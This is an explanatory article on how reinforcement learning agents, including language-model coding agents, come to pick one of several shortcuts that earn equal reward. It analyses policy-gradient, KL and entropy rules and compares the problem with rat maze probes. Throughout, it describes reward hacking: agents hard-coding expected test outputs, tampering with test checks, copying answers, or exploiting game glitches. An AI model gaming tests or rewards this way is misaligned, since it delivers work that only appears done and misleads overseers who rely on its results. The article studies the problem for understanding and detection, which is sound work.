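# How reinforcement learning agents choose among shortcuts that earn the same reward

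## Agents, rewards and shortcuts

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot arm or a folder of files on a computer. It receives a numerical score, called the reward, for the results of its actions, and over many attempts the training procedure changes the agent so that behaviour that earned reward becomes more common. The method is attractive because designers only have to define success, without demonstrating the right behaviour. This also creates an old problem, because an agent can often meet the definition in ways its designers never wanted.

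When an unwanted behavior earns more reward than the wanted one, the reward itself explains what the agent learns. The result is harder to explain when both earn the same reward. For example, a program that passes its tests because it is correct gets the same score as one that passes because the tests no longer check anything. Which of the two will training produce, and could anyone have predicted it?

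### How reward changes behaviour

In a gridworld, an agent moves one square at a time on a small board. Its situation, or state, is the square it stands on, and its actions are moves north, south, east and west. In a simple case, reaching the exit square earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while every other move earns 0. The agent's policy $\pi$ is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks an action in each state, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$.

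Training aims to raise the return, which is the total reward of an episode. Many set-ups discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. If exiting earns a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that exits on its fifth move has a return of $0.9^4$, or about 0.66, and one that exits on its ninth has a return of about 0.43. Without discounting, both have a return of 1.

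Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Suppose the policy keeps a number, a preference, for each action in each square, and converts the four preferences into probabilities by raising $e$ to each of them and dividing by the sum. For every action $a$ that the agent took in state $s$, the procedure then changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$$

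Here $G$ is the return that followed the action, $\alpha$ is a step size, and $b$ is a baseline, typically the average return so far. The last term is the direction of parameter change that makes that action more probable. The update moves the parameters in this direction if the return is above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it is below.

For example, in a new policy, all four preferences are 0, so each direction has a probability of 25 per cent. The agent happens to go east and later reaches the exit, for a return of 1. With a baseline of 0 and a (very large) step size of 1, the preference for east rises by 0.75 and each of the others falls by 0.25. This one success nearly doubles the probability of going east from that square, to about 48 per cent.

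The rule does not depend on why the action worked. It also reinforces only what the agent did, so even an excellent route gets no reinforcement if the agent never tries it.

### The same training in a language model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. When developers train such a model by reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. The prompt is the state. The action can be the entire response, as in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025). The update is then the response's reward multiplied by the direction that makes the response more probable, which is the gridworld rule applied to a much larger action.

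The reward can come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known one or running tests on code. Researchers call the second method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Lambert stresses that both use the same policy-gradient algorithms. *ReSyn* (2026), which describes a system for generating training tasks, sets out the usual loop. The model generates several candidate solutions to a question, a verifier scores each one 1 or 0, and the update makes the solutions that scored 1 more likely and the others less likely.

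In one common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), how much more likely a response becomes depends on the rewards of the others in its group. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the response's advantage, which replaces $G - b$ above. If two responses out of eight pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and GRPO reinforces none of them, whatever mixture of methods they used.

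The two passing responses get the same +1.73 even if one reached the answer by sound reasoning and the other by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) marks the correctness of the reasoning and of the final answer separately, and the reward depends only on the answer. The paper argues that training still favours correct reasoning. That can happen if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. The preference then comes from the difference in success rates, so this mechanism would not favour sound reasoning over an unsound method that always succeeds.

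### Intended solutions, shortcuts and reward hacks

The intended solution of a task is the way its designers meant the agent to earn the training reward. A shortcut is any other way of earning it. Despite the name, a shortcut can be long and laborious.

Some shortcuts involve no mistake in the scoring. Suppose the exit happens to be beside a green tile on every training board. An agent that has learned to head for green correctly earns full reward, because it reaches the exit. The designers will notice that it is heading for green rather than for the exit only when they move the tile. Green is a cue here, meaning a feature of the input that predicts the rewarded action.

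A reward hack is a shortcut that exploits a flaw in how the reward is computed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early description of it as a clever "easy" solution that formally maximises the objective while perverting the designer's intent. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes and disables its own vision so that it finds none. Skalse and co-authors gave a formal definition in 2022, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises: a reward function is hackable when optimising it can decrease the true reward. Calling a reward function hackable therefore means that this decrease is possible, not that a given agent will cause it.

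Many writers use "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" as synonyms. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which a model learns during training, from specification gaming, in which a model already in use exploits a task's specification. The distinction is worth keeping because a model can exploit a flawed task that it never encountered in training.

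Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compiled the best-known collection of cases, which had about 60 entries when they described it in *Specification gaming* (2020). In one case, the designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face to one block's height above the table. If the two blocks are equally tall, stacking would have raised the face to about the same height and earned nearly the same reward. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the agent's choice to difficulty, because picking up one block and placing it on another is harder than flipping it.

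*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a newer collection, contains 26 anecdotes, 16 of them not documented before. One comes from Jakob Foerster, who worked on teams of agents learning to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. Rewards rose during training, and the researchers took this for progress. When they watched the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in opponent program, a fairly competent player, then took control of the units and fought the battle for them. The researchers fixed the boundary rather than the reward, so Dharna and colleagues classify the case as a weakness of the environment, separate from flaws in the reward signal, though they concede that the border between the two is fuzzy. It is a reward hack in the sense above, because the reward computation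 credited the agents with victories that another program had won.

They again explain the agents' choice by difficulty. Fighting well requires precise control of each unit and coordination among several agents, while leaving the field requires neither. This is plausible, but nobody measured the difficulty of either solution in advance, and it is always possible to find some way in which the chosen solution was easier after the fact.

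Such collections also leave out the runs in which nothing odd happened, so 60 or 86 anecdotes can show that agents take shortcuts but not how often an agent with a choice takes one. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) makes the related criticism that the known cases are largely observational, identified only after a system has taken an unintended route. It responds by building an environment with a known gap between the reward and the true objective.

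### A coding agent with four ways to pass

Suppose an agent built on a language model has to write a program. It works in a folder of files, and when it finishes, a set of tests runs. The agent gets a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Four kinds of behaviour can earn a reward of 1.

| Solution | What the agent does | Training reward | How the program fares on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
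| A | Solves the problem | 1 | Works |
| B | Hard-codes the outputs that the visible tests expect | 1 | Fails on most of them |
| C | Alters the check so that everything passes | 1 | May not work at all |
| D | Copies an answer left in the environment | 1 | Works, if the copied answer is right |

A is the intended solution, and the other three are shortcuts. Published work on coding agents describes similar shortcuts. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, gives each agent a folder with a problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs them. The agent can view and edit all of these. The benchmark's list of possible hacks includes hard-coding, editing the test files, and submitting a program that reads the test file as it runs. The last falls somewhere between B and D. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), on rewards for coding agents, classes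 B as visible-test overfitting and C as test-oracle tampering, where the oracle is whatever decides that an output is correct.

D is the hardest to delimit, because programmers routinely look things up and the line between research and copying has to be drawn somewhere within that practice. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes training a small coding agent to repair existing software, counts it as a hack when the agent requests from the network the fix that the project has already adopted for the bug. It does not count fetching data linked to the bug report.

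Even a strict check can leave shortcuts open. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes rewards from deterministic checkers, such as unit tests, as reliable and "not directly manipulable by the policy". This is true when the agent only submits text and the tests run where it cannot reach them. If the agent can edit the folder that holds the tests, C becomes possible. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) cites work in which models trained by reinforcement learning interfered with their evaluation and got passing scores without correct programs. Locking the tests away would stop C but do nothing about D. It might not stop B either, because B requires only that the agent can see or infer what the tests expect.

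Hidden tests help more. *EvilGenie* holds back a random 30 per cent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. A program of type B will usually fail these tests, and so will the product of C if it never worked. A correct answer copied from elsewhere passes them all, so distinguishing D from A by results alone would require a new problem with no answer available for the agent to copy.

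### What the reward leaves open

If one response of each of the four kinds appeared in the same training group, all would receive the same advantage. This is a reward tie, meaning that several solutions can earn the same reward in training. Something other than the reward must determine which of the four the agent learns.

Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which an agent's starting policy seemed to affect whether it learned a shortcut. Researchers at OpenAI trained a model on videos of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools, and then continued with reinforcement learning. A glitch in the crafting menu could make an item appear in the player's inventory without any crafting, and the reward function counted the item as obtained. The agent learned the glitch when it started from the broad model, but not when it started from a specialised version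 that had learned only from the first few minutes of people's games. Because the reward function was the same in both cases, no one could have predicted this difference from the reward function alone. The glitch and normal crafting were not perfectly tied, since the fake items are useless for making better tools and so forfeit later rewards. The researchers offered their explanation of the difference only as a hypothesis.

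The usual informal answer, that agents take whatever is easiest, can mean several things in the coding example. B takes fewer tokens to write than a real solution when there are three visible tests, but may take far more when there are three hundred. C might need only one small edit, yet a model that has hardly ever seen programmers tamper with their tests may almost never try it, and training cannot reinforce what the model does not try. D is trivial once the agent has found the answer. On a simple problem, A may be both the shortest program and the first thing the model writes. Predicting that the agent will take the easiest of the four therefore requires specifying what "easiest" means and finding out whether training favours solutions that are easy in that sense.

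## What it means for two solutions to earn the same reward

Asking which of two solutions is easier makes sense only if both earn the same reward, which can be hard to establish. Two ways of passing a set of tests may both score 1 but differ in how long they take or how often they work, and training can respond to both differences. If an agent ends up with the faster or more reliable one, the reward may fully explain its choice.

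### Ties depend on the training situations

The return of a single episode depends partly on luck, so theorists compare policies by their expected return, written $J(\pi)$. This is the average return over the episodes that a policy produces in training. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, express it as a sum over states and actions:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

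Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the average number of times policy $\pi$ takes that action in that state during an episode, with later occasions discounted.

A reward tie is a set of policies with the same $J$. Under the formula, policies in a tie can behave differently and have different visit counts, as long as the differences in those counts, multiplied by the reward, sum to zero. Skalse and colleagues mention the simple case of an agent that can walk round an obstacle in several ways, where the choice of route changes the squares it visits but not the reward it collects.

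The visit counts also depend on where training places the agent, so two solutions tie only for a particular set of training situations. In the green-tile example, heading for green and heading for the exit both have an expected return of 1. If the designers move the tile on one board in a hundred, and the agent that heads for green never finds the exit on those boards, its expected return falls to 0.99 and the two solutions no longer tie.

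### Three meanings of "the same reward"

People who call two solutions equal often mean that they have the same maximum reward. In the coding example, solving the problem and altering the check can both earn the maximum reward of 1. This equality is easy to determine from the reward function, but it is a poor predictor of which solution the agent will learn.

Solutions with the same maximum reward can have different returns if the reward shrinks with time or length. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.904, if it arrives after 10 steps, and about 0.669 after 40. A 10-step shortcut earns about 35 per cent more than a 40-step intended solution, so an agent that prefers the shortcut is maximising its return. A length penalty has the same effect on a language model. If a correct answer earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001, a correct answer of 500 tokens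 earns 0.95 and one of 3,000 tokens earns 0.70.

Even a tiny penalty can matter under GRPO, which computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight responses to a question pass, but four use a short method and earn 0.999 after the penalty, while four use a longer one and earn 0.998. The average is 0.9985 and the standard deviation is 0.0005, so the short responses get an advantage of +1 and the long ones get −1. The advantages would be the same if the gap were 0.25 instead of 0.001.

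Discounting can create ties as well as break them. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with two states, in which two policies differ only when they start in the second state. From there, one policy collects a reward of 2 and then nothing, while the other collects 1 at every step for ever. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the endless stream is worth $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$, so the two policies tie. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the stream is worth 2.5, so the second policy earns more.

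Earning the same reward can also mean having the same expected reward at the agent's current skill. Suppose that success earns a reward of 1, and that a hack now works 95 per cent of the time and the intended solution 60 per cent, though both could reach 100 per cent with practice. If the agent tries each half the time, its average return is 0.775. With that average as the baseline, attempts at the hack score 0.175 above it on average and attempts at the intended solution 0.175 below, so the policy-gradient rule shifts probability towards the hack. The intended solution's higher potential reward helps only if the agent gets better at that solution before it stops trying it.

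The effects of delay and skill also compound. If the hack takes 10 steps and the intended solution takes 40, their discounted values are about 0.86 and 0.40. The hack is then worth more than twice as much to the agent, even though both solutions have the same maximum reward.

In many anecdotes about easy shortcuts, the shortcut may have earned more reward than the intended solution. For example, the StarCraft agents that left the battlefield handed their units to a fairly competent program. If that program won more often than the agents could at their own skill level, leaving earned more reward than fighting, and easiness isn't needed to explain the choice.

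### Indifference and reversal

Two solutions can earn the same training reward when the designers strongly prefer one of them. It is tempting to call any such reward function hackable, but the definition that Skalse and colleagues give is stricter. Let $J_1$ be the expected return under the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, and $J_2$ the expected return under the proxy, the reward that training uses. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

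$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Both inequalities are strict, so the proxy must reverse the true ranking of some pair of policies. Giving the two policies equal scores is not enough.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but the proxy reward is 1 for each.

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy reward | True reward |
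|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 (attic), 1.5 (bedroom) or 2 (kitchen) |
| Two | 2 | 2.5, 3 or 3.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 |

The eight possible plans have eight different true values but only four different proxy scores. Many plans that the owner ranks differently therefore get the same score, but the proxy never reverses the owner's ranking, so the pair is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy a simplification. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the pair becomes hackable, because the attic and bedroom together are worth 2.5, less than the kitchen alone, but get a proxy score of 2 while the kitchen gets 1.

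If a proxy is unhackable, a policy change that raises the proxy return never lowers the true return. The definition does not restrict changes that leave the proxy return the same, so it does not determine which of several tied policies an agent adopts. In another version of the example, all three rooms are truly worth 1 but the proxy omits the kitchen. This pair is also unhackable. A robot that cleans every room and one that cleans all but the kitchen both get a proxy return of 2, so a robot could switch from the first policy to the second and lose a third of the true reward even though its proxy return stays the same.

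The same applies to a coding agent that alters the check when it could have solved the problem. This is a reward hack in the ordinary sense, because the agent exploits a flaw in the reward computation, but the tie between those two policies does not by itself make the reward hackable. With a slightly different pair of policies, though, the reward reverses the designers' preference. An agent that always alters the check earns 1, while one that solves the problem 99 per cent of the time and otherwise submits nothing earns 0.99, yet the designers would much rather have the second.

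Skalse and colleagues prove that if the comparison includes every policy that chooses its actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. So if a proxy gives equal value to some policies that the designers would rank differently, but not to all policies, it must reverse the designers' ranking of some other pair. The result does not hold for a finite list of policies, such as the robot's eight plans, where useful unhackable proxies can exist.

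### Why theorists stipulate a tie-breaking rule

Skalse and colleagues only ask whether a reversal exists, so they don't have to specify which of two tied policies an agent would choose. A theorem about what an agent will do must specify this, because "the policy with the highest expected reward" is ambiguous when several policies tie.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward for outcomes tends to cause catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. In the paper's model, the agent knows its environment and carries out the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The theorem concerns the true value of that policy, so the model must specify which policy the agent carries out when several tie for the highest expected proxy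 reward.

A rule called consequentialist tie-breaking uses two numbered lists, one of every possible probability distribution over outcomes and one of every policy. When options earn the same reward, the agent picks the outcome distribution with the lowest number. If several policies produce that distribution, it picks the lowest-numbered policy. The numbering is arbitrary, and the rule is a mathematical convenience rather than a prediction about trained agents.

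It still matters that the outcome is chosen before the policy. In the simplest example that Marklund and colleagues give, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and a policy chosen at random is more likely to lead to a safe outcome than an outcome chosen at random is to be safe. They motivate this with a humanoid robot, which would probably just fall over if given random motor commands but could change the world disastrously if it skillfully pursued a random goal.

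Suppose a blindly chosen policy is safe with probability 0.9, a blindly chosen outcome is safe with probability 0.01, and the agent's proxy reward is the same for every outcome, so all the options tie. An agent that breaks the tie by taking the lowest-numbered attainable outcome is safe with probability 0.01, but if it took the lowest-numbered policy instead, it would be safe with probability 0.9. The reward and the agent's knowledge are the same in both cases, so the tie-breaking convention accounts for the whole difference. The proof explicitly relies on the convention to calculate the value of pursuing an uninformative reward. The convention would matter much less for a proxy with few ties.

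Marklund and colleagues also model an agent of limited capability, and here ties need no numbered list. This agent has a starting distribution $P_0$ over policies and pays a penalty for departing from it. It chooses the distribution $P$ that maximises $\lambda$ times the expected proxy reward minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $P_0$, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The solution is

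$$P(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda J_2(\pi)}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. Two tied policies have the same exponential factor, so they keep the relative probabilities with which they began. If one was nine times as likely as the other at the start, it remains so at any value of $\lambda$.

### How a probe test reveals the choice

An observer can sometimes tell which solution an agent has learned by watching it, as when a coding agent edits its test files. In other cases, such as the green tile, the tied solutions can produce identical behaviour throughout training. Telling them apart then requires a probe test, a situation in which the tied solutions lead to different behaviour. Researchers now run probe tests on neural networks, but the method is much older and was classically used on rats.

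*Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) traces these experiments to a dispute between two American psychologists. Edward Tolman thought animals learn a map of their surroundings, while Clark Hull thought they learn habits that connect a stimulus with a movement. The experiments used a cross-shaped maze or a T-maze, which leaves out the arm opposite the start.

Suppose a rat always starts from the north arm of a maze and always finds food in the west arm. It can learn where the food is (place learning) or learn to turn right at the junction (response learning). Both solutions take it along the same path to the same food, so they have the same maximum reward and the same delay. Starting the rat from the south arm tests which one it has learned. A rat that learned the place will turn left into the west arm, while a rat that learned the turn will go right into the east arm.

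In their well-known 1946 comparison, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained separate groups of rats on tasks in which only one of the solutions worked, starting each rat from two opposite arms. They did not use this probe. According to Whyte (2009), *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats*, all the rats in the place group reached the criterion of ten errorless trials in a row, but only three of the eight in the response group did so within 72 trials. Place learning was therefore quicker under those conditions, but a rat with both solutions available might still have used the response solution.

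Blodgett and McCutchan soon made both solutions available at once. Their rats had one landmark, a reflective disc outside the maze. For the probe, the experimenters moved the disc to the opposite side of the room, and most rats still made their usual turn. As Goodman points out, even a rat that followed the disc might only have learned a habit of running towards it. Later experimenters surrounded the maze with many objects and changed the starting arm instead.

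Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine...*, used this later design. They trained rats from the same start box for 14 days, with four trials a day, and probed them on day 8, after 28 training trials, and on day 16, after 56. Control rats went to the trained place on day 8 but made the trained turn on day 16. The food and the route to it were the same throughout, so the reward cannot explain the change.

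Packard and McGaugh also tested what the rats could do without the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus. Three minutes before each probe, they silenced one of these brain regions in some rats by injecting lidocaine, an anaesthetic.

| Injection | Day 8 probe | Day 16 probe |
|---|---|---|
| Saline (control) | Place | Response |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Response |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Place | Place |

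The caudate result on day 16 is the most informative. By then the control rats were relying on the turn, but rats without a working caudate nucleus went back to the place. They had kept the earlier solution even though it no longer controlled their behaviour. *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, Packard's encyclopedia article, describes the place solution as "un-masked". The probe had identified only the solution in use, not every solution the rats had learned.

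The order in which the solutions appear also varies. Goodman's review finds that rooms full of visible objects favour place learning, while bare rooms and stress favour response learning. Rats swimming to a hidden platform in a water maze often show no initial preference or start with the turn. The psychologist Frank Restle concluded in 1957 that rats are not by nature place learners or response learners. A probe result therefore applies to one stage of training in one kind of environment, and the same caution seems sensible for artificial agents.

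### What a probe can miss

A probe can only separate the solutions its designers thought of. Starting the rat from the opposite arm doesn't separate place from direction, because a rat that returns to the west arm reaches the same place by heading in the same compass direction. In 1949, Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews separated the two by shifting the whole maze sideways between trials. Rats that could rely only on place made the most errors, and groups that could rely on a constant direction made the fewest. Some of the "place learners" in other experiments may therefore have been following a direction.

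A choice between two arms cannot distinguish all three solutions (place, turn and direction), so Whyte used several probes in a water maze with 33 rats. Shifting the maze sideways separated place from the other two, and starting from the opposite side separated turn from the other two. Turning the maze by 90 degrees, and combining the sideways shift with the opposite start, helped to separate the rest. Direction and turning were both more common than place.

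Mixed strategies are another difficulty. Packard and McGaugh gave each rat a single probe on each test day, so a rat that would have gone to the place 60 per cent of the time counted as a place learner if it went there on that probe. A group result of "no preference" is also ambiguous, because half the rats might always go to the place and half always make the turn, or every rat might choose at random. Only repeated probes of the same animal could distinguish these cases.

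But repeating the probe can change what it measures. Whyte describes an experiment in which Chang and Gold (2003) probed rats after every 20 training trials, up to 100. Five of the six rats showed place learning on the first probe, and the trend reversed on all the later ones. This agrees with the shift that Packard and McGaugh found, but by the later probes the rats had already experienced at least one probe and might have learned from it.

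Researchers can avoid this problem with a trained neural network by fixing its parameters and running any number of probes on identical copies. The unfamiliar situation may still affect the choice, because a learner may respond to the change itself or fail to detect a change that the test depends on. In 2003, Skinner and colleagues suggested that rats did so badly at place learning when the maze moved sideways because they didn't notice the move. The view from the two positions was probably very similar. When the researchers rotated the maze instead, which made the starting points easier to tell apart, rats learned the place task as quickly as the others.

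## Which solution training finds and reinforces first

A probe test can show which solution an agent has learned, but not why the agent learned it. The most direct explanation involves only the learning process. Training reinforces only what the agent tries, so a solution that the starting policy often produces has a head start over an equally good one that it rarely produces. On this account, the agent ends up with the solution that has higher learnability, which is how quickly training raises a solution's probability from a given starting policy. A learnable solution can be long and complicated if the starting policy already comes close to producing it.

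How much a head start matters depends on the training rule. Four common rules, applied to the same tie, lead to three different results.

### One tie under four rules

In a simple example, an agent makes one choice per episode. At first it picks solution 1 with probability 0.05, solution 2 with probability 0.01, and a third option, which stands for everything else, with probability 0.94. Both solutions earn a reward of 1, and the third option earns 0. As in the gridworld example, the policy keeps a preference $\theta_i$ for each option and uses the softmax to convert the preferences into probabilities $p_i$. Preferences of $\ln 5$, 0 and $\ln 94$ give these starting probabilities, because their exponentials are 5, 1 and 94, which add up to 100. For now, training uses exact averages instead of samples and takes very small steps.

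The expected reward is $J = p_1 + p_2$. Ordinary policy gradient changes each preference at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

The bracket equals $1 - J$ for both solutions, so their rates differ only in the factor $p_i$, which appears because the agent gets more reinforcement for what it does more often. The preference for solution 1 therefore initially rises five times as fast as the preference for solution 2. That makes solution 1 more probable relative to solution 2, which increases the difference in speed.

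Dividing one rate by the other gives $d\theta_1/d\theta_2 = p_1/p_2 = e^{\theta_1 - \theta_2}$. It follows that

$$e^{-\theta_1} - e^{-\theta_2} = \text{constant}$$

In this case the constant is $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$. As success becomes certain, $\theta_1$ grows without limit and the first term shrinks to 0, so $e^{-\theta_2}$ must approach 0.8. The preference for solution 2 started at 0 and cannot rise above $-\ln 0.8$, or about 0.22, however long training lasts. The agent chooses solution 1 about 17 times as often as solution 2 when it succeeds half the time, and about 155 times as often when it succeeds 99 per cent of the time; in the limit, it chooses only solution 1.

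Natural policy gradient adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters currently affect the policy's probabilities. In this example the adjustment removes the factor $p_i$, so each preference changes at the rate $r_i - J$. Because both solutions earn the same reward, their preferences now rise equally fast and the ratio of their probabilities stays at 5:1. The agent ends up using solution 1 in 83 per cent of episodes and solution 2 in 17 per cent.

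The third rule penalises departures from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the policy before reinforcement learning. It maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the reference. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this rule:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

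This has the same form as Marklund and colleagues' model of a limited agent, so tied solutions again keep their starting ratio, which is 5:1 here. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier $e^{r/\beta}$ for each solution is about 7.4, and the agent picks solution 1 on 27 per cent of episodes, solution 2 on 5 per cent and something else on 68 per cent. With $\beta = 0.1$, it picks the two solutions on 83 and 17 per cent of episodes and almost never fails.

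The last rule adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of randomness that is highest when all options are equally probable. This bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, so the starting probabilities don't affect the best policy, which makes all successful options equally probable. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) connects the two terms in this way and proves that the best policy under a KL penalty gives every action some probability if the reference policy does.

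| Training rule | Effect on the tie | Solution 1's share of successes | Solution 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax policy gradient | Widens any lead | 100% | 0% |
| Natural policy gradient | Keeps the starting ratio | 83% | 17% |
| KL penalty | Keeps the reference policy's ratio | 83% | 17% |
| Entropy bonus | Equalises tied options | 50% | 50% |

Two recent papers differ on what causes the collapse in the first row. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that without a penalty term, every distribution over correct responses is equally optimal. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the expected-return objective itself, and argues that a KL penalty only opposes that pressure. But the first two rules in the table maximise the same objective, and only one of them collapses. At least in this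 example, the objective allows collapse but doesn't require it, and the collapse comes from how ordinary policy gradient maximises the objective.

### How far the calculation carries over

The KL result holds only when both solutions earn exactly the same reward. If solution 2 earned 1 and solution 1 earned only 0.9, a penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ would multiply the odds in favour of solution 2 by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which more than cancels its 5:1 disadvantage.

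Reversing the direction of the divergence makes the penalty more resistant to such differences but does not remove the problem. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for this forward version, in which a strategy's probability is proportional to its reference probability divided by $\lambda - R$, where $R$ is the strategy's reward and $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Strategies with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio. But according to the paper's bound, a strategy that the reference policy uses 1 per cent of the time will be used at least 95 per cent of the time once its reward exceeds every rival's by about 20 times $\beta$. With the ordinary penalty, a lead of about 7.5 times $\beta$ is enough.

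The two penalty results also describe where training would end up if it ran long enough, but it may stop far from that point. With a weak KL penalty and ordinary policy gradient, solution 1 can still gain share quickly at first. The penalty then pushes solution 2 back towards its reference share, but the push on its preference is still multiplied by $p_2$, so solution 2 recovers more slowly the rarer it has become.

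An entropy bonus divides probability equally among options, so the result depends on how the options are defined. For a language model, the options are complete responses. If there are three ways to write solution 1 and only one way to write solution 2, the bonus favours giving solution 1 75% of the probability and solution 2 25%.

Sampling matters more than any of this, because real training uses the results of particular attempts rather than the average effect of every option. The agent in the example needs 20 attempts on average to find solution 1 and 100 to find solution 2. With groups of eight attempts, as in the GRPO example, 34 per cent of first groups would contain solution 1 and 8 per cent would contain solution 2. Solution 2 will still be found first in one run out of six.

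In such a run, luck can undo much of solution 1's head start. With a step size of 1 and a baseline of 0, a first success with solution 2 raises its probability from 1 to about 6 per cent and cuts solution 1's lead from 5:1 to about 1.8:1. If the first success is with solution 1, the lead grows to about 13:1. Large steps make the result depend more on the order of early successes, so two runs from the same starting policy can end up with different solutions. Small steps average out the luck and bring training closer to the exact calculation.

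GRPO can also stop the takeover before it is complete. At a success rate of 99 per cent, all eight attempts pass in about 92 per cent of groups of eight, and those groups produce no update. Solution 2 might then survive indefinitely at a fraction of a per cent, too rare for most tests to detect but still available if the rewards later change.

The calculation was also tabular, with a separate parameter for each option. In a neural network, the same parameters affect many options and situations, so reinforcing one solution can make another more or less likely. If two ways of cheating on a coding test both begin by opening the test file, rewarding one makes the other easier to find. If nearly the same edit disables the check on every problem, practice on one problem helps with the next, though careful debugging might transfer just as well. Two solutions that start out equally likely can therefore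 differ in how easily an agent learns them, and the tabular calculation doesn't show which is easier.

### The implicit bias of policy gradient

When many solutions achieve the best possible score, a training method may consistently favour some of them. Theorists call this an implicit bias because the objective doesn't specify the preference. One of the few results on implicit bias in reinforcement learning seems to contradict the winner-take-all calculation. In *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021) prove that a simple training method with no entropy bonus stays near the optimal policy of highest entropy. In every state, that policy chooses among all the best actions with equal probability.

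An actor-critic method has two parts. The critic estimates how much return each action will bring, and the actor, which is the policy, changes its preferences according to those estimates. Hu and colleagues study a version in which preferences, rewards and the environment's transitions are all linear functions of the input features. They show that with high probability, the KL divergence between the highest-entropy optimal policy and every policy that training passes through is at most

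$$\ln k + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $k$ is the number of actions and $\gamma$ the discount factor.

The update and the starting point explain the apparent conflict. The actor adds each action's estimated value to its preference. In the tabular case, this is natural policy gradient, which preserves the ratio between the probabilities of tied actions. All the weights start at zero, so every action begins with the same probability, and keeping tied actions at 1:1 produces the highest-entropy optimum. A policy that began at 5:1 would stay at 5:1 under the exact tabular version of the same update. A language model never begins with all its options equally likely, because pretraining on text has already made some more likely than others.

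The guarantee is also very loose. With four actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is about 101. In a single state with two tied actions, a policy could give one of them a probability of $10^{-88}$ and still satisfy the bound. That is enough for the theorem's purpose of ensuring that the agent never entirely stops exploring, but it barely constrains how evenly a trained agent will divide its choices. Hu and colleagues describe this type of bias as weak.

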